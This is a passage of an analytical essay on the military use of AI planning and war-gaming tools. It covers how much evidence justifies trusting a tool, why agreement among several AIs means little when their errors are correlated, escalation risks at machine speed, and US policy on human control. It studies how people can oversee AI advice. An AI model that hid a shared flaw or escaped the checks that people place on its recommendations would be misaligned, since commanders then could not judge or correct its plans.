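Suppose a headquarters wants to be reasonably sure that more than 90 per cent of a tool's plans succeed. A tool that succeeds exactly 90 per cent of the time has a 0.9ⁿ chance of succeeding *n* times in a row, which falls below 5 per cent when *n* reaches 29. The headquarters therefore needs 29 successes in a row, or 46 trials if one plan fails. At six field exercises a year, 29 trials would take almost five years, and the developers would probably have replaced the software several times by then.

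The trials also have to be relevant to the decision. Twenty-nine sensible supply schedules would be little help in deciding whether to march an army away from its supplies. The record should include strange plans, with the tool's predictions written down in advance. It should also include some plans that the staff would have rejected, because otherwise nobody learns how often the staff is wrong to reject them. Wins in the simulator where the tool trained should count for very little.

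Grant had far fewer than 29 successful campaigns behind him, and his earlier attempts to take Vicksburg had failed. Sherman had other reasons to trust him. He could question Grant, he knew what Grant was trying to achieve, and Grant would be with the army to change the plan if it went wrong. An AI tool could also revise its plan during the battle, but the commander would have to decide whether to trust each revision.

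A more serious weakness in the comparison is that Grant had already chosen the plan, and Sherman had to decide whether to obey. A commander with an AI adviser has Grant's job, which is to pick a plan and answer for it. Vicksburg shows why a subordinate might carry out a plan he doubts, but it gives a commander much less reason to adopt a plan that nobody at headquarters can defend.

### When three AIs agree

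Hill and Blair base their remedy on a check used in field artillery. Before a battery fires, two people calculate the aim independently, and the mission goes ahead only if their answers match closely. Hill and Blair would have several independently developed AIs work on the same military problem. If the AIs agreed, their plan would go to the commander; otherwise, people would investigate.

Agreement between AIs is strong evidence if they make unrelated mistakes. Suppose three AIs answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a landing will succeed, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 51.2 per cent of cases (0.8³) and all three are wrong in 0.8 per cent (0.2³), so only about 1.5 per cent of their unanimous answers are wrong.

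Now suppose a shared flaw misleads all three tools in one case in ten, perhaps because they were trained on the same mistaken account of the enemy's missiles. Each tool is still right 80 per cent of the time overall, so it must be right in 88.9 per cent of the other cases.

| | Independent errors | Shared flaw in one case in ten |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 51.2% | 63.2% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 10.1% |
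| The tools disagree | 48.0% | 26.7% |
| Unanimous answers that are wrong | 1.5% | 13.8% |

With the shared flaw, a unanimous answer is about nine times as likely to be wrong. The tools also agree more often, in 73 per cent of cases instead of 52, so a staff that saw only the answers might trust them more.

Choosing a plan differs from answering yes or no because there are many ways to be wrong, so tools are less likely to agree on a wrong answer by coincidence. If each question had ten equally tempting wrong answers and three tools made independent errors, fewer than one in 5,000 of their unanimous answers would be wrong. But if the shared flaw led all three to the same bad plan, almost 14 per cent of their unanimous answers would still be wrong.

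### How often language models share errors

Different language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

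Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been with independent errors. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula turns this correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

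*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

By this measure, three leading models from three companies provided little more independent evidence than one. On a second set of questions, about safety, the models were right 71 per cent of the time individually but only 68 per cent by majority vote.

Agreement between models is a much better guide to the right answer in some subjects than in others. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers solve problems separately. On 30 competition maths problems, Liu used their most common answer to choose among one model's 12 attempts at each problem. This picked a correct attempt for 57 per cent of the problems, the best possible result, since the model had no correct attempt at the rest. Taking the majority answer from that model's own attempts gave 37 per cent. The four models never all gave the same wrong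 answer to these problems, but they did so on 3 per cent of graduate science questions and 14 per cent of questions in a broad test of knowledge. Liu attributes the last figure partly to the multiple-choice format, which forces wrong answers to coincide.

Models tend to make different maths errors because there are many ways to get a calculation wrong. Judging what an enemy will do may be more like answering the knowledge questions, where models can all have learned the same misconception. Evidence from forecasting also suggests that models share errors, but it is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 questions about real events. It measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which produces a high correlation by itself because all three models faced the same outcome. If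 half the events happened and the forecasts were unrelated guesses with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the errors would still have a correlation of about 0.74.

Choosing dissimilar models can reduce the overlap in their failures. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how much a compression program could shorten their texts when it processed them together. Texts that share more patterns can generally be shortened more. After correcting for how often each model used particular characters, they found that the most dissimilar pairs had about half as much shared failure beyond chance as the most similar pairs. The dissimilar pairs still failed together more often than chance would predict, and nobody has yet shown that a panel chosen this way gives better answers.

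None of these experiments concerned war plans. The simulator is an even more obvious source of shared error for programs that learn by fighting simulated battles. Three companies could train three quite different programs in AFSIM, and all three might learn to exploit the same fault in its radar model. To be independent, the tools would need different simulators, different data about the enemy and different scoring rules, as well as different developers.

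A headquarters can test this before it relies on the tools' agreement. Staff could give all the tools a scenario with a planted error, such as a fuel depot that no longer exists, and count how many produce plans that depend on it. If all three do, their agreement should carry little weight when that kind of information is in doubt.

### Originality and the agreement test

Artillery crews have an advantage that Hill and Blair's machines would lack. A firing problem has one correct answer within a small tolerance, so two careful people should arrive at nearly the same numbers. But a campaign may have several good plans, so if one tool recommends landing in the north and another in the south, both could be right.

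Gunners also correct their aim by watching where the first shell lands. Hill and Blair compare this to disagreement between AIs, which they think can expose hidden faults. But an observer who sees a shell land 200 metres short learns how far it fell from the target, while comparing two AIs' answers shows only how far apart they are. Someone still has to find out which answer, if either, is close to the truth.

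The agreement test is also likely to stop the plans that worry Hill and Blair most. If only one tool in three finds a plan as original as Grant's, the tools will disagree, and a person will have to decide on a strange plan that the other two did not recommend. Yet a minority can easily be right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

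Agreement between the tools is more useful for routine questions with clear answers, such as whether a convoy has enough fuel. But in the example with independent errors, the tools disagree in 48 per cent of cases, so staff would still have to review 144 out of 300 questions. They would also need to check the other cases occasionally, because a flaw shared by the tools could otherwise go unnoticed.

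### Two sides at machine speed

If both sides use fast analysis, each may respond to the other before anyone has thought about where the exchange is leading. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, compares this danger to the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. A large sale of futures contracts set off rapid trading between computer programs, and US share prices plunged within minutes. Each program's response might have looked sensible on its own, but their combined effect made the fall worse. Human investors then sold too and pushed prices down further, which shows that adding people does not always calm a system down.

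Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices move too fast, but no equivalent body can stop both sides in a war. A paper that makes this comparison, co-written by a serving battalion commander, suggests that a treaty could require military AI to scale back attacks when a measure of escalation rises too quickly. It acknowledges that an aggressor might take what it wanted while staying below the threshold. The two sides would also have to agree on the measure and trust each other not to switch the mechanism off.

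The comparison with trading programs fits automatic weapons better than war-gaming tools. The programs traded on their own, but a planning tool's advice has to go through a staff, and ships may need days to carry it out. A cyberattack or a missile launch takes much less time. The danger therefore depends on how quickly people approve the advice and their forces can act on it, as well as on the computer's speed.

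The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which published the Taiwan war-game, ran a related test with 29 experienced national security professionals in early 2023. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a crisis between two invented nuclear powers, in which the players led one and chose how to respond as the other escalated. Only one of the two groups of players knew how far the rival had adopted AI.

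The two groups showed no statistically significant difference in overall strategy or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. But in the last round, after widespread conventional attacks, the group that did not know about the rival's AI retaliated significantly harder with conventional weapons. Its members hoped a strong response would end the fighting and make up for what they did not know.

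These games are useful evidence that secrecy about AI can affect a crisis, but they do not show that machine speed is safe. With about 15 people in each group, they could easily have missed a difference of 30 percentage points. The designers also fixed the rival's moves in advance, so the two sides could not escalate in response to each other, and the players did not have to keep pace with a machine.

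Chinese experts also worry about escalation. Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, reviewed more than 50 Chinese articles, most by authors connected to the armed forces or the defence industry. Nearly all those that discussed AI and escalation predicted that AI would make crises harder to control. Their authors were concerned about the pace of operations, decisions left to machines, and systems that nobody could explain. Official Chinese military theory, by contrast, holds that China can control a crisis and benefit from it.

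These articles are not official guidance, and Chinese commanders may act differently. But the articles weaken the assumption that China will accept whatever its machines recommend. They also suggest that the two governments share an interest in discussing how they use AI in a crisis.

Some writers see shorter decision times as a more realistic danger than an AI that decides to start a war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that leaders will never hand a decision as important as a nuclear launch to AI. It presents manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, which use AI to help avoid sensors and defences, as a greater concern. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to assess a reported nuclear attack, but these missiles can get much closer before anyone detects them, which could leave less than ten. The article therefore recommends that arms control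 concentrate on weapons that reduce this time.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that AI could also give leaders more time to think, by recognizing a launch faster. If a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive and software cuts the time needed to identify it from eight minutes to two, leaders have 18 minutes instead of 12. The article also argues that countries confident of being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack have less reason to take risks with AI.

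War-gaming can help in the same way if staffs use it before a crisis. A government that has already examined 50 possible responses to a blockade has less to work out when one begins. But if each side believes the other's tools can produce a new plan every few minutes, both may feel pressure to decide faster even when the military situation has not changed.

### Which rules cover advice

The best-known US policy on military AI, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), sets rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It does not cover most AI war-gaming and simulation tools, because a program that recommends a campaign plan or plays the enemy in a war-game is not a weapon system in the ordinary sense.

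That boundary could move. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. It argues that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Such a definition could cover some targeting tools but would still exclude a war-game about which ships to buy. In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described continuing disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

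US targeting doctrine is moving towards less direct human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, covers an unpublished revision that the Pentagon approved in April. The revision describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Neither the doctrine nor the statement specifies how well that person must understand the machine's advice.

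Nuclear commitments go a little further. The US defence act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the use of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" seems to cover some kinds of advice, but an official who passed on an AI's recommendation without understanding it might still count as a human in the loop.

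Two broader sets of rules do cover advisory tools. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which about 60 countries have endorsed, applies to decision-support systems as well as weapons, but it is not legally binding. The Pentagon's rules require simulations that support its decisions to be validated for their intended use. An office that relied on an AI-generated plan would therefore have to show that the underlying simulation was good enough for that purpose, but not that anyone understood why the plan won.

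The law of war also applies to any attack in the plan, whether a person or a program proposed it. Commanders must judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. They can't make that judgement without knowing what the plan would strike, who might be nearby and what the attack is supposed to achieve. A commander could meet this duty without knowing how a program found the plan, but not by approving a list of targets only because three programs agreed on it.
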